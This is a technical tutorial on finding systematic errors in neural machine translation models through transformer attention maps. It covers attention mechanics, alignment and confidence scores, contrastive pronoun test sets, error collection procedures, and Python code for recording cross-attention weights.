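# Locating errors in translation models by inspecting attention heads

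## Attention heads and translation errors

Attention heads are the units that carry information from one token to another in a transformer, the neural network design behind most present-day machine translation. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Each head computes its own weights, between 0 and 1, that determine how much information it takes from each token it can access. Anyone who can run the model on their own machine can record these weights and draw them as an attention map. Researchers and engineers use these maps to look for the origin of systematic errors, which are mistakes that a translation model repeats under similar conditions, such as giving a German pronoun the wrong gender or regularly omitting a clause from long sentences.

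Attention maps are one of the few ways a person can inspect how a translation model works. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) observed that the reasons for a model's word choices lie "buried in large matrices of real-numbered values", and they saw a clear need for better analysis tools. An attention map at least has rows and columns labelled with words. But its weights are only one intermediate quantity in a long calculation, and interpreting them correctly requires some knowledge of that calculation.

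### How a transformer translates

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer as an encoder-decoder model, in which an encoder reads the source sentence and a decoder writes the translation. Before either part runs, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, usually keeping common words whole and breaking rare ones into pieces. For instance, a system that Koehn and Knowles tested splits the German verb "einkesselte" ("closed in on") into "ein", "kes", "sel" and "te". The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the original base version, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, because attention alone doesn't account for word order.

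The encoder passes these vectors through a stack of layers, six in the original. Each layer begins with self-attention, in which each token takes in information from every token in the source sentence. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Both steps add their result to their input vector instead of replacing it. By the top of the stack, the vector for "bank" may also carry information from "river" a few words away.

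The decoder produces the translation one token at a time. At each step, its input is the target prefix, the part of the translation already written. Each decoder layer contains two kinds of attention. Decoder self-attention moves information among the tokens of the target prefix. Cross-attention moves information from the encoder's output into the decoder, and it is the only route from the source sentence to the translation. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the latest position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which held about 37,000 tokens in the original English-German system. In the simplest procedure, the model appends the most probable token to the target prefix and repeats the step until it produces the end token. Many systems instead use beam search, which keeps several partial translations and chooses among them later. Vaswani and colleagues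 kept four.

During training, the decoder receives the whole reference translation at once, so a mask prevents each position from attending to later ones. The mask sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity, which makes their attention weights zero, so a map of decoder self-attention always has an empty triangle where the later tokens would be. A map of encoder self-attention has no such triangle, because source tokens can attend to words on both sides.

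Most large language models are decoder-only. The prompt, source sentence and translation form one sequence, and only masked self-attention passes information between tokens, so there is no cross-attention to display. Attention from the translation to the source appears as a rectangle in the self-attention map, where the rows of the translation tokens cross the columns of the source tokens. Weights in this rectangle are not directly comparable with cross-attention weights, because each row sums to 1 across the prompt, the source and the translation so far. The mask also applies within the source sentence, so a source word cannot draw on the words after it, as it could in an encoder.

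### One head, worked through

A head multiplies the incoming vectors by learned matrices to obtain three new kinds of vector. The token that the head is updating supplies a query, and every token that it can draw on supplies a key and a value. In cross-attention the queries come from the decoder, while the keys and values come from the encoder. Vaswani and colleagues give the calculation as

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

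where the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, 64 in the original. The product $QK^{T}$ contains one score for each pair of query and key, and the score is high when the two vectors point in similar directions. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive shares that sum to 1: it raises the number $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results.

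Suppose that a model is translating the French "maison rouge" into English. It has written "red" and is about to write "house". The source consists of three tokens, "maison", "rouge" and the end token, and one cross-attention head arrives at the scores 2, 1 and 0 for them. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, with a sum of 11.11, which gives these weights:

$$\frac{7.39}{11.11}\approx 0.67,\qquad \frac{2.72}{11.11}\approx 0.24,\qquad \frac{1.00}{11.11}\approx 0.09$$

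The head's output is 0.67 times the value vector of "maison", plus 0.24 times that of "rouge", plus 0.09 times that of the end token. The layer concatenates this output with those of its other heads, multiplies the result by another learned matrix, and adds the product to the vector at the current position.

The scores in this example include the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. Each key has 64 entries, so the divisor is 8 and the raw products were 16, 8 and 0. Without the division, "maison" would receive a weight of 0.9997 and the other two tokens almost nothing. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the scaling because they suspected that such extreme distributions leave almost no signal for training.

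The three weights form one row of the attention map. If the scores for the other two steps happen to be the same numbers in a different order, the full map for this head is:

| Token the model predicts | maison | rouge | end token |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| house | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| end token | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

A graphical display replaces the numbers with shades or with lines of varying thickness. Each row shows where the head took its information when the model predicted that row's token. Here the largest weights in the first two rows are in reverse order because French puts the adjective after the noun. Each column shows which predictions drew on a given source token. The weights in a row always sum to 1, even when nothing in the source is relevant to the prediction. Columns do not have to sum to 1, so a source token can receive almost no weight across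 a whole sentence.

Attention maps can be misread in two ways. First, the row for "house" comes from the step at which the latest token in the target prefix was "red", so software that labels rows by input token shifts every label by one place. Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*, index their maps by the predicted token for this reason. Second, a token's contribution depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. If the value vector of "maison" were a tenth as long as that of "rouge", "rouge" would add more to the output despite its smaller weight.

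### How many heads there are

Several heads work in parallel because a single head can produce only one weighted average per token. Vaswani and colleagues varied the number of heads while holding computation constant. The model with one head per attention module scored 0.9 points below the best setting on BLEU (a measure of overlap with a reference translation), and the model with 32 heads did slightly worse than those with 8 or 16.

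Mąka and colleagues studied two widely used translation models, Opus-MT English-German and the multilingual NLLB-200. In both, each encoder layer contains one attention module and each decoder layer contains two. Opus-MT English-German has 6 encoder layers and 6 decoder layers, with 8 heads per module, for a total of 144 heads. The version of NLLB-200 with about 600 million parameters has 12 encoder layers and 12 decoder layers, with 16 heads per module, for a total of 576.

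| Model | Encoder self-attention | Decoder self-attention | Cross-attention | Total heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus-MT English-German | 48 | 48 | 48 | 144 |
| NLLB-200, 600M | 192 | 192 | 192 | 576 |

One sentence therefore yields 144 maps in the smaller model, and a sample of fifty sentences yields 7,200. Mąka and colleagues label every head to keep track of the maps. For example, d-2-11 is head 11 in the self-attention of the second decoder layer, while labels with "e" and "c" refer to the encoder and to cross-attention. Some heads specialise, which would be obscured by averaging over all heads, although an average would be easier to inspect.

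### From alignment pictures to single heads

Attention maps are older than the transformer. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) added attention to a recurrent network, which processes a sentence word by word. Earlier encoder-decoder models compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector and lost accuracy on long sentences. The new model computed a separate weighted average over the source positions for each target word. It had one set of weights per target word and no separate heads, so a single picture could show all of its attention for a sentence.

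Bahdanau and colleagues printed the attention weights for four sentences as greyscale grids, with the English source along one axis, the French translation along the other, and lighter cells for larger weights. Most of the light cells lay on the diagonal. Where "European Economic Area" became "zone économique européenne", the order was reversed, with the weight for "zone" on "Area" and the weights for the next two French words on "Economic" and then "European". In another sentence, the model translated "the man" as "l'homme" and put weight on both English words when it wrote "l'", which makes sense because the form of the French article depends on the noun after it. They chose one of the four sentences arbitrarily and the other three at random from sentences of 10 to 20 words with no unknown words, so the sample left out much of what makes translation difficult. They used the grids to show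 that the mechanism worked, and nobody was yet using them to diagnose errors.

The authors described the weights as a soft alignment, by analogy with word alignment, the pairing of source words with the words that translate them. Och and Ney (2003), in *A Systematic Comparison of Various Statistical Alignment Models*, define an alignment as a set of links between positions in the two sentences. Any word may have several links or none. The German "übermorgen" links to all four words of "the day after tomorrow", for instance. Because human annotators often disagree about idioms, free translations and function words, Och and Ney asked them to mark two sets of links: sure links $S$ for unambiguous pairs, and possible links $P$, which include the sure ones and add the doubtful cases. The alignment error rate compares a predicted set of links $A$ with both:

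$$\mathrm{AER}=1-\frac{|A\cap S|+|A\cap P|}{|A|+|S|}$$

For example, a sentence might have six possible links, four of which are sure. If a program proposes five links, of which three are sure, one is only possible and one is in neither set, its error rate is $1-(3+4)/(5+4)$, or about 22%. A program's error rate is 0% if it proposes every sure link and nothing outside the possible ones.

The usual method of obtaining an alignment from attention weights links each target word to the source word with the highest weight. In the example above, it links "house" to "maison" and ignores the 0.24 on "rouge". Koehn and Knowles ran a comparable test on recurrent models in six translation directions, checking how often the source word with the highest attention weight matched the one chosen by fast-align, a conventional alignment program. In five directions, the two agreed for 72.5% to 78.0% of words.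 From German to English, they agreed for only 14.9%, and in the example printed in the paper, every weight appeared to be one position away from the expected word. Koehn and Knowles had no intuitive explanation for this, and the translations were still of high quality.

Attention and alignment differ for understandable reasons. As Koehn and Knowles point out, a model may need a verb's subject and object to translate the verb correctly, and every source vector already contains information from the rest of the sentence. Some weights, however, have no intuitive explanation. The tutorial *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) reproduces one of the 2014 pictures and notes that "said" has nearly equal links to the French "dit" and to a full stop. It concludes that attention does not replace a dedicated alignment method.

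In transformers, attention averaged over the whole network matches word alignment poorly. In *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment* (2019), the average of all attention weights gave alignment error rates well above 50%, and combining both translation directions still left the rate at 50.9%. Adding an attention layer for alignment lowered it to 27.1%. Och and Ney's best statistical models had reached 8.7% on French-English parliamentary debates, though the comparison is rough because the data differ. Averaging is part of the problem. *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* (2021) starts from the finding that some heads align words better than others, and replaces the plain average with one that weights each head by its estimated effect on the prediction.

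When Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, they included pictures of individual heads in an appendix. The pictures showed self-attention in the fifth encoder layer as lines between the words of a sentence, with a different colour for each head. Several heads connected "making" with the distant words "more difficult", which complete the phrase. Two heads had sharply concentrated weights for the pronoun "its". From these examples, Vaswani and colleagues had the impression that the two heads were "apparently involved in anaphora resolution", the task of working out what a pronoun refers to. The pictures showed only the source sentence, without its translation, but they led later researchers to examine single heads.

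### The errors in question

The table lists types of error that recur in the literature on translation models. Koehn and Knowles recorded the examples of the copied verb and the hallucination; the other examples are illustrations.

| Error | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Part of the source has no counterpart in the translation | "the old red house" becomes "la maison rouge" |
| Repetition | A word or phrase occurs more often than the source warrants | "la maison rouge rouge rouge" |
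| Untranslated copying | A source word stays unchanged although it needs translating | German "einkesselte" reappears in "police einkesselte him" |
| Wrong word sense | The translation fits another meaning of the source word | The "bank" of a river becomes German "Bank" (a financial institution), not "Ufer" |
| Wrong pronoun or gender | The gender does not match the person or thing referred to | "It" for a lamp becomes German "es", although "Lampe" requires "sie" |
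| Hallucination | A fluent translation, or part of one, is detached from the source | German "Schaue um dich herum" ("Look around you") becomes "Switches to paused" |
| Wrong output language | The model writes in a language other than the requested one | A request for Ukrainian produces Russian |

Copying is correct for most surnames, so it is not always clear whether a copied word is an error. An older phrase-based system, which assembles translations from stored word sequences, copied the German verb "einkesselte" into its output. The neural system translated the same clause fluently but wrongly as "police stabbed him". A reader who doesn't know German would notice the copied verb but have no reason to doubt the neural system's version.

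One sentence can also contain several types of error. Bahdanau and colleagues gave a model without attention a sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients for a diagnosis or a procedure, based on the doctor's position as a member of hospital staff. The French output uses "diagnostic" twice and omits the procedure. In the final clause, the decision depends on "son état de santé", his state of health.

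Errors of this kind often depend on identifiable conditions, so looking for a cause inside the model is worthwhile. Koehn and Knowles got the hallucination about switches when they gave a line from film subtitles to a system trained on software documentation. A system trained on subtitles translated the line correctly. They also estimated that their neural system dropped 3,769 of 64,379 source words, while a phrase-based system with the same BLEU score dropped 2,274. These rates come from recurrent models of 2017 and cannot be assumed to hold for current systems.

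### What it means to locate an error

"Locating errors" covers three separate tasks: finding the faulty sentence in a large body of output, finding the faulty word in that sentence, and finding the part of the model that caused the error.

Attention maps are a poor starting point for finding faulty sentences. A program that reported every sentence whose attention weights stray from the expected word pairs would have flagged nearly every sentence from Koehn and Knowles's German-English system. Most of those sentences were translated well, so someone has to identify the wrong translations by other means.

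An attention map shows which tokens each head drew on when the model predicted a particular word. Once a reader has marked "es" as the wrong pronoun, the row for "es" shows whether the noun "Lampe" was among those tokens. An omitted word has no row, so the reader has to look at the column of the untranslated source word and the row of whatever the model wrote in its place. In both cases the reader must already know about the error, because the map does not mark words as wrong.

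Attention maps can suggest which part of the model is responsible for an error. Each map belongs to one head, so an unusual row identifies a specific head to examine. The map does not establish that this head caused the error, and researchers dispute how far attention weights explain a model's output at all. Mąka and colleagues found heads that gave considerable weight to the words a pronoun depends on but had no measurable influence on the model's ability to choose the right pronoun. They also found heads that gave these words little weight but improved the model's accuracy when the researchers forced the weight up. A map alone would have led to the wrong heads in both cases. The cause may also lie in the feed-forward networks, which have no attention maps.

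## Collecting translations that are likely to be wrong

Diagnosis starts with a set of translations that share one error and comparable translations in which the model got the same thing right. A single striking attention map is weak evidence because every sentence produces so many maps. Suppose a researcher calls a row of a map unusual if fewer than 5% of correct translations show anything like it. About 7 of the 144 heads in Opus-MT English-German could then look unusual in any one sentence, even in a good translation. Across fifty translations with the same error, a head unrelated to the error should look unusual in two or three. A head that looks unusual in thirty is worth testing.

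Correct translations provide a baseline for how each head normally behaves. A head may put most of its attention weight on the final full stop whenever the model writes a wrong pronoun, but it may also do this when the pronoun is right, and a researcher who looks only at the errors can't tell whether it does.

Researchers have collected faulty translations in two main ways. They have ranked ordinary output by scores computed from the attention weights, and they have built test sets around a choice that models often get wrong.

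### Ranking translations by their attention weights

In *Visualizing Neural Machine Translation Attention and Confidence*, Rikters, Fishel and Bojar (2017) presented a tool that sorts a translated document by such scores and needs no reference translations. They designed it for recurrent models, which have one attention map per sentence.

The scores rest partly on column totals. Because every row sums to 1, the column totals average about 1 when the translation is as long as the source. A total far below 1 may mean that the model skipped a source token, and a total far above 1 may mean that it translated the token repeatedly. If $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight that target token $i$ gives to source token $j$, the coverage penalty that Wu and colleagues introduced in 2016 is

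$$\mathrm{CP}=\beta\sum_j \log\left(\min\left(\sum_i \alpha_{ij},\,1\right)\right)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. It counts only neglect. Rikters and colleagues wanted to count excess as well, so they defined a coverage deviation penalty, averaged over the $J$ source tokens:

$$\mathrm{CDP}=-\frac{1}{J}\sum_j \log\left(1+\left(1-\sum_i \alpha_{ij}\right)^2\right)$$

With natural logarithms and $\beta=1$, a single source token adds the following amounts to each penalty, before the division by $J$:

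| Total attention received | Coverage penalty | Coverage deviation penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.30 |

The coverage penalty is more sensitive to omissions than the deviation penalty because it grows without limit as the total approaches zero. The deviation penalty never exceeds 0.69 for a neglected token, but it also detects repetition. It can penalize correct translations too. The German "übermorgen" corresponds to four English words, so its total may well approach 4 in a perfect translation. In *Confidence through Attention*, Rikters and Fishel (2017) suggested replacing the 1 in the formula with the number of target tokens that a source token normally produces, but left this for later work.

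Two further scores, the absentmindedness penalties, measure how widely the weights scatter. They use entropy, which is 0 when all the weight falls on one token and highest when every token receives the same share. The penalty for the output averages the entropy over the $I$ target tokens, with a negative sign:

$$\mathrm{AP}_{out}=\frac{1}{I}\sum_i\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\log\alpha_{ij}$$

The published formula has an extra minus sign, but the published scores are negative, like the ones here. In the "maison rouge" example, the row for "house" has an entropy of about 0.83, out of a maximum of 1.10 for three tokens. The input penalty, $\mathrm{AP}_{in}$, applies the same calculation to the columns after rescaling each to sum to 1.

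The overall confidence is the sum of the three scores. For display, the tool converts each score $X$ into a percentage, $e^{-CX^2}$, where $C$ is 1 for the coverage deviation penalty and 0.05 for the others. In one example, a model translated a Latvian sentence about 71 traffic accidents as a statement about the "European Year of Intercultural Dialogue". The translation's scores of −0.900, −2.809 and −2.137 add up to −5.846, which converts to a confidence of 18.11%. The percentage helps with sorting translations but does not estimate the probability that a translation is right.

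### The copied sentence that scored 95%

The same tool gave a confidence of 95.44% when an English-Latvian system copied "Kepler measures spin rates of stars in Pleiades cluster" word for word instead of translating it. The attention for each copied word fell on the same word in the source, so coverage was perfect and the weights were hardly scattered. Sorting a document by confidence would have placed this sentence among the best.

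Rikters (2018), in *Debugging Neural Machine Translations*, added an overlap penalty to deal with this failure:

$$\mathrm{OP}=(0.8+0.01L_t)\,(3-5(1-S))\,(0.7+S)\tan S$$

Here $L_t$ is the length of the translation, and $S$ is its similarity to the source on a scale from 0 to 1, based on the longest stretch of text they share. The tool subtracts the penalty only if $S$ is at least 0.3. The length term lowers the penalty for short sentences, because they can be translated correctly with most of their words unchanged. For example, "Thanks Barack Obama." becomes "Paldies Barack Obama." in Latvian, which keeps two of the three words. The confidence of the Kepler sentence fell to 25.02%, but the printed formula would lower it to about 4%, so anyone who reimplements the penalty should compare their results with those of the published code.

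Rikters also offers some rules of thumb:

- Check short sentences in which the confidence or any of its component scores is below 30%.
- Check sentences of ten or more words that overlap heavily with the source. An overlap of 50% can be normal in a sentence of a few words, but in a longer one it suggests that the system left part of the source untranslated. If whole sentences come back untranslated, look in the training data for pairs with identical source and target.
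- Do not count a sentence as an error merely because its BLEU score is low. If its other scores are normal, the translation is often good and simply worded differently from the reference.

On the 2017 percentage scale, an absentmindedness score drops below 30% only if the average entropy exceeds 4.9, which is impossible with fewer than about 135 tokens. For short sentences, the 30% rule can therefore apply only to the coverage score and the overall confidence.

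Rikters and Fishel compared these confidence scores with human judgement by asking volunteers to choose between translations by two systems for 200 sentences in each direction between English and Latvian. Where the volunteers preferred one translation, the scores matched their choice in about 54% of cases from English to Latvian and only about 42% from Latvian to English, which is worse than chance. (These shares follow from the reported Kendall correlations of 0.086 and −0.153.) Choosing between two translations of one sentence is harder than spotting a gross failure, so the scores may still help find the worst output. But with agreement this low, somebody has to read every sentence that the ranking brings up.

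A set collected in this way has a more serious flaw when the next step is to inspect attention maps, because sentences selected for scattered attention will show scattered attention in the maps, whatever caused the errors. It is safer to use the scores to discover that a type of error exists, and then collect more cases by criteria that don't involve attention, such as a text search.

The system in *Visual-Interactive Neural Machine Translation* (Munz, Väth and colleagues, 2021) lets users filter for sentences that combine low confidence with a high coverage penalty. Munz and colleagues expect translations of these sentences to be worse than those that meet only one condition. After finding a faulty sentence, users can sort the rest of the document by similarity to it to look for the same fault. In a German Wikipedia article on machine translation, the abbreviation "MÜ" appeared 29 times,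 and the model never translated it as "MT". A filter for domain-specific terms was enough to find this error, without any attention score.

### Attention entropy in models with many heads

A transformer complicates the ranking because each head has its own entropy. Adding up the weights does not help. When Rikters tried this with a convolutional model that had 15 layers in each half, every source token appeared to be linked to every target token. Munz and colleagues had the same problem when they averaged the layers of a transformer. They instead used the cross-attention of the second-to-last decoder layer, averaged over its heads, because it gave the clearest alignment.

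*Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation* by Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020) tested whether the entropy of cross-attention predicts translation quality. Professional translators rated translations of Wikipedia sentences from 0 to 100 in six language pairs, and the researchers correlated the ratings with several signals from the model. In the table, a positive number means that lower entropy, or a higher probability, went with better ratings, and 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

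| Language pair | Entropy, average of all heads | Entropy, best single head | Average log-probability of the translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinhala-English | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Nepali-English | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Estonian-English | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Romanian-English | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| English-German | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| English-Chinese | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

The best head did much better than the average in most pairs, so averaging loses useful information. But finding that head requires human ratings, which the method was meant to avoid. In five of the six pairs, the probability that the model assigned to its own translation was a better signal than even the best head, and any translation system computes that probability anyway. Fomicheva and colleagues point out that words in different languages do not map directly onto each other, so high entropy need not indicate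 a poor translation.

Yankovskaya and Fishel (2021), in *Direct Exploitation of Attention Weights for Translation Quality Estimation*, used a trained model to determine which heads matter. For their entry in a competition at the WMT 2021 translation conference, they compared standard machine-learning methods, which they gave 48 entropies per sentence (one for each cross-attention head), with a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, which they gave the complete set of cross-attention maps. They trained the best version of this network first on 300,000 sentences with automatic quality scores and then on human ratings.

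On the 2021 test sentences, the network's predictions correlated with human ratings at 0.55 for Estonian-English and 0.37 for English-German. The best method that used only entropies reached 0.48 and 0.34. A correlation of 0.55 accounts for about 30% of the variation in the ratings. Choosing sentences to read by their predicted ratings should therefore turn up more bad translations than choosing at random, but the predictions explain too little of the variation to reliably label individual sentences.

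Their comparison of layers is more useful for inspection. When they predicted how much editing a translation needed, the last three decoder layers alone gave a correlation of 0.43 for English-German, the same as all six, while the first three gave only 0.14. The gap was smaller for Estonian-English, at 0.54 against 0.49, so the early layers are sometimes informative.

All these tests concern whole sentences. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, tested whether entropy can be used to find the wrong words within them. They used three larger models: the encoder-decoder models mBART-50 and NLLB 3.3B, and Aya23-35B, a decoder-only language model with 2,560 heads. Human annotations or corrections showed which words were wrong. The table gives average precision, which measures how well a ranking puts the wrong tokens first.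 For a random ranking, it equals the proportion of tokens that are wrong.

| Signal | mBART-50 | NLLB 3.3B | Aya23-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Attention entropy, mean of all heads | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Attention entropy, maximum of all heads | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Improbability of the chosen token | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Entropy of the output probabilities | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

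Attention entropy was barely better than chance. Sarti and colleagues did not test single heads, and they calculated entropy over the whole available context, including the target prefix, so a well-chosen cross-attention head might still do better. But output probabilities are a simpler and more accurate way to collect errors, and trained quality-estimation models were more accurate still.

*Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models and Transformer-Based Machine Translation* (2026) reports a more favourable result for English and Tamil. Datasets with lower attention entropy had higher scores on BLEU and on chrF, which measures character overlap. However, the study compares whole datasets, some of them very noisy, so this result does not help in choosing sentences within a dataset.

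In decoder-only models, the coverage scores also need an adjustment. The source receives only part of each row's weight, so the totals for source tokens can fall well below 1 even in a good translation. Rescaling the source part of each row to sum to 1 would restore 1 as the reference point, but it would also hide how little weight the source received.

### Test sets built around one choice

With a contrastive test set, there is no need to search ordinary output for errors. Each example contains a correct translation and one or more copies in which a single choice is wrong. Forced decoding gives the model's probability for each version, and the model passes if it assigns the highest probability to the correct one. A failed example comes with the source, the position of the error and the right answer.

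ContraPro tests how models translate English "it" into German. Its 12,000 examples, described in *A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation* (Müller, Rios and colleagues, 2018), come from film and television subtitles, with 4,000 each for "er", "sie" and "es". In one example, the source sentence is "It could get tangled in your hair", and the sentence before it mentions a bat. "Fledermaus" (bat) is feminine, so the correct translation is "Sie könnte sich in deinem Haar verfangen". The two wrong versions begin with "Er" and "Es" and are otherwise identical. All three are grammatical on their own, so choosing between them requires the earlier sentence.

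To find suitable examples, Müller and colleagues ran programs that identify what each pronoun refers to. They kept a sentence pair only if the two pronouns were aligned with each other and the nouns they referred to were too. In the training data they used, "it" was aligned with "es" in 33% of cases, "sie" in 8% and "er" in 6%. ContraPro has equal numbers of examples for the three German pronouns, so a model that always preferred "es" would score only 33.3%.

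The noun is in the same sentence as the pronoun in 2,400 examples, in the preceding sentence in 7,075, and further back in the rest. Only the 2,400 are useful for locating a faulty head in a model that translates one sentence at a time, because in the others the model never receives the noun along with the pronoun. Some "es" examples also lack an identified noun, because the German program did not resolve "es" and Müller and colleagues had to rely on the English analysis. These examples cannot be used to measure attention from the pronoun to its noun.

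The Large Contrastive Pronoun Testset (LCPT), which Lopes and colleagues published in 2020, covers the same problem in translation from English to French. For example, if "it" refers to a chair, "It costs a lot" should become "Elle coûte cher", not "Il coûte cher", because "chaise" is feminine.

ctxPro extends the range beyond "it". Wicks and Post (2023), in *Identifying Context-Dependent Translations for Evaluation Set Production*, wrote rules for each language that pick out sentences whose translation depends on context. The rules cover gender, formality and animacy in pronouns, omitted verb phrases, and nouns whose inflection is ambiguous. For example, "Are you coming?" becomes "Kommst du?" to a friend in German and "Kommen Sie?" to a stranger. In an answer such as "I do", the translation may need the verb that "do" stands for. The gender and formality sets cover English into German, French,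 Polish, Russian and Spanish, according to *You Are What You Train* (2025).

The original ctxPro checks whether the expected word appears in the model's own translation. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) turned it into a contrastive set by replacing the expected word with another from the same category. Some replacements may be ungrammatical, which can make them easy to reject on grammar alone. The formality and inflection examples also do not mark which earlier words determine the correct one, so there is no specific token pair to look for in an attention map.

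Ordinary quality measures barely detect these errors. Suppose a test set has 2,000 sentences of 20 words each, and 40 of them contain a wrong pronoun. Only one word in a thousand is wrong, and BLEU gives it no more weight than any other word. COMET, a neural model trained to predict human quality ratings, is also insensitive to such small mistakes. When Maka and colleagues retrained one head of a language model, the model's accuracy on ContraPro rose by 2.72 percentage points, but BLEU fell from 21.41 to 21.33 and COMET from 0.7862 to 0.7857.

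Müller and colleagues stress that a model might prefer the correct version to the wrong ones in a contrastive test, yet write something entirely different when it translates freely. During the test, the model also receives the correct translation of the earlier sentences, whereas in normal use it has to rely on its own.

### Assembling the set

The following procedure combines these methods into a set that suits the inspection of attention maps.

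1. Define the error narrowly enough for two people to agree on it. "English 'it' becomes 'es' although the noun is feminine" is a usable definition, while "bad pronoun" is not. Even professionals disagree about errors in general: when six editors corrected the same translations for the data that Sarti and colleagues used, each editor's changes matched those of the others with an average precision of only 0.28, against 0.17 for random marking.

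2. Collect candidates from a contrastive test set if one covers the error, and otherwise by searching the output for the words involved. Let the model translate each candidate freely, and keep the cases in which it actually makes the mistake. Someone who knows both languages should confirm them.

3. Find a correct translation to match each error. The correct version of the same contrastive example will not do, because the model computes the attention row for the pronoun before it has seen the pronoun. With the same source and the same target prefix, the rows for "sie" and "es" are identical. The control has to be a different sentence in which the model chose correctly, with the same required pronoun, the same distance to the noun and a similar length. For omissions, a suitable control is a sentence of similar length and structure that the model translated in full.

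4. Collect enough cases for the number of heads. With 50 errors and 50 controls, the difference in how often a head shows a given pattern has a standard error of up to 10 percentage points. A search through 144 heads needs a threshold of about 3.6 standard errors to keep the risk of a single false alarm below 5%, so only differences of about 36 points would stand out. With 200 of each, the figure is 18 points. ContraPro is large enough for this, since a model with an accuracy of 83% fails about 2,000 of its examples.

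5. Set aside part of the collection, perhaps half, before looking at any maps. The head that looks most suspicious among 144 owes some of its prominence to chance, and only fresh sentences can show how much. Split the data by document, so that sentences from one film do not end up on both sides. ContraPro records the document of origin for each example. Use the reserved part once, after settling on the heads to test.

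## Extracting attention weights and choosing a display

Once the errors and their matched controls are ready, the next step is to record every head's attention weights for each sentence. Most of this is bookkeeping, but mistakes are hard to notice later because a mislabeled map looks as orderly as a correct one. The instructions below use Transformers, an open-source library from Hugging Face that can run Opus-MT, NLLB-200 and many large language models.

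### Recording the weights

The first step is to fix and record the model, the tokenizer and the library version. Two tokenizers can split the same word differently, which changes the rows and columns of every map. The library changes quickly. Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists version 5.22.0 for 29 October, ten minor versions after the June documentation. An update can also remove the attention weights from a model's output. According to the change record *Fix CLIPOutput attentions not being returned*, CLIP, a model for images and text, returned an empty value instead of attention weights after the move to version 5.

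The library offers several implementations of attention, and most users now run one that doesn't return weights. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* explains that they all perform the same computation in different ways. The basic implementation, "eager", builds the full grid of weights in memory. FlashAttention works through the grid in small blocks to save time and memory, so it never has a complete grid to return. The default, SDPA, is a function in PyTorch, the software the library runs on. In the library's current code, SDPA returns only the attention output and logs a warning if the user requests weights.

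Older tutorials can mislead on this point. In 2024 the library would switch to the eager implementation automatically when a user requested weights under SDPA, according to the documentation in *Add support for sdpa*. Now the user has to choose "eager" when loading the model. Custom implementations may not return weights, so a program should check for them before continuing.

The eager implementation needs more memory, which matters little for single sentences. For a sentence pair with 30 tokens on each side, the 576 maps of the smaller NLLB-200 model contain about 520,000 weights, or 2 megabytes at 4 bytes each. A language model with 2,560 heads that reads a sequence of 500 tokens produces 640 million weights, or 1.3 gigabytes even at 2 bytes each. With such a model, it makes sense to process one sentence at a time and save only the rows and columns needed.

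The next decision is whether to record the weights while the model translates freely or afterwards, by forced decoding. Recording during translation is awkward because the library returns the weights step by step, so each map has to be assembled from its rows. Beam search complicates this further. In the forum thread *T5*, a user who ran the T5 encoder-decoder model with four beams received more sets of cross-attention weights than the translation had tokens, and guessed that the extra sets came from partial translations on the other beams.

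It is easier to let the model translate freely, save the result, and feed it back in a single forced pass. Because the mask prevents each position from attending to later ones, every row comes out as it did in the original run, apart from rounding. Two precautions keep the forced pass faithful:

- Save the token numbers as well as the text. If the tokenizer processes the text again, it may split a word differently from the way the model wrote it.
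- Use the model's own faulty translation, even if a better reference exists. If the reference differs anywhere before the error, the target prefix differs too, and the row for the error no longer shows the conditions under which the model made it.

These lines of Python carry out the whole procedure for one sentence:

```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForSeq2SeqLM, AutoTokenizer

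name = "Helsinki-NLP/opus-mt-en-de"
tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
model = AutoModelForSeq2SeqLM.from_pretrained(
    name, attn_implementation="eager").eval()

source = tokenizer("Greedy banks lend money", return_tensors="pt")
with torch.no_grad():
    written = model.generate(**source)      # start token, translation, end token
    result = model(**source,
                   decoder_input_ids=written[:, :-1],   # tokens fed in
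                   output_attentions=True)

rows = tokenizer.convert_ids_to_tokens(written[0, 1:])  # tokens predicted
columns = tokenizer.convert_ids_to_tokens(source.input_ids[0])
one_map = result.cross_attentions[4][0, 2]  # fifth layer, first sentence, third head
```

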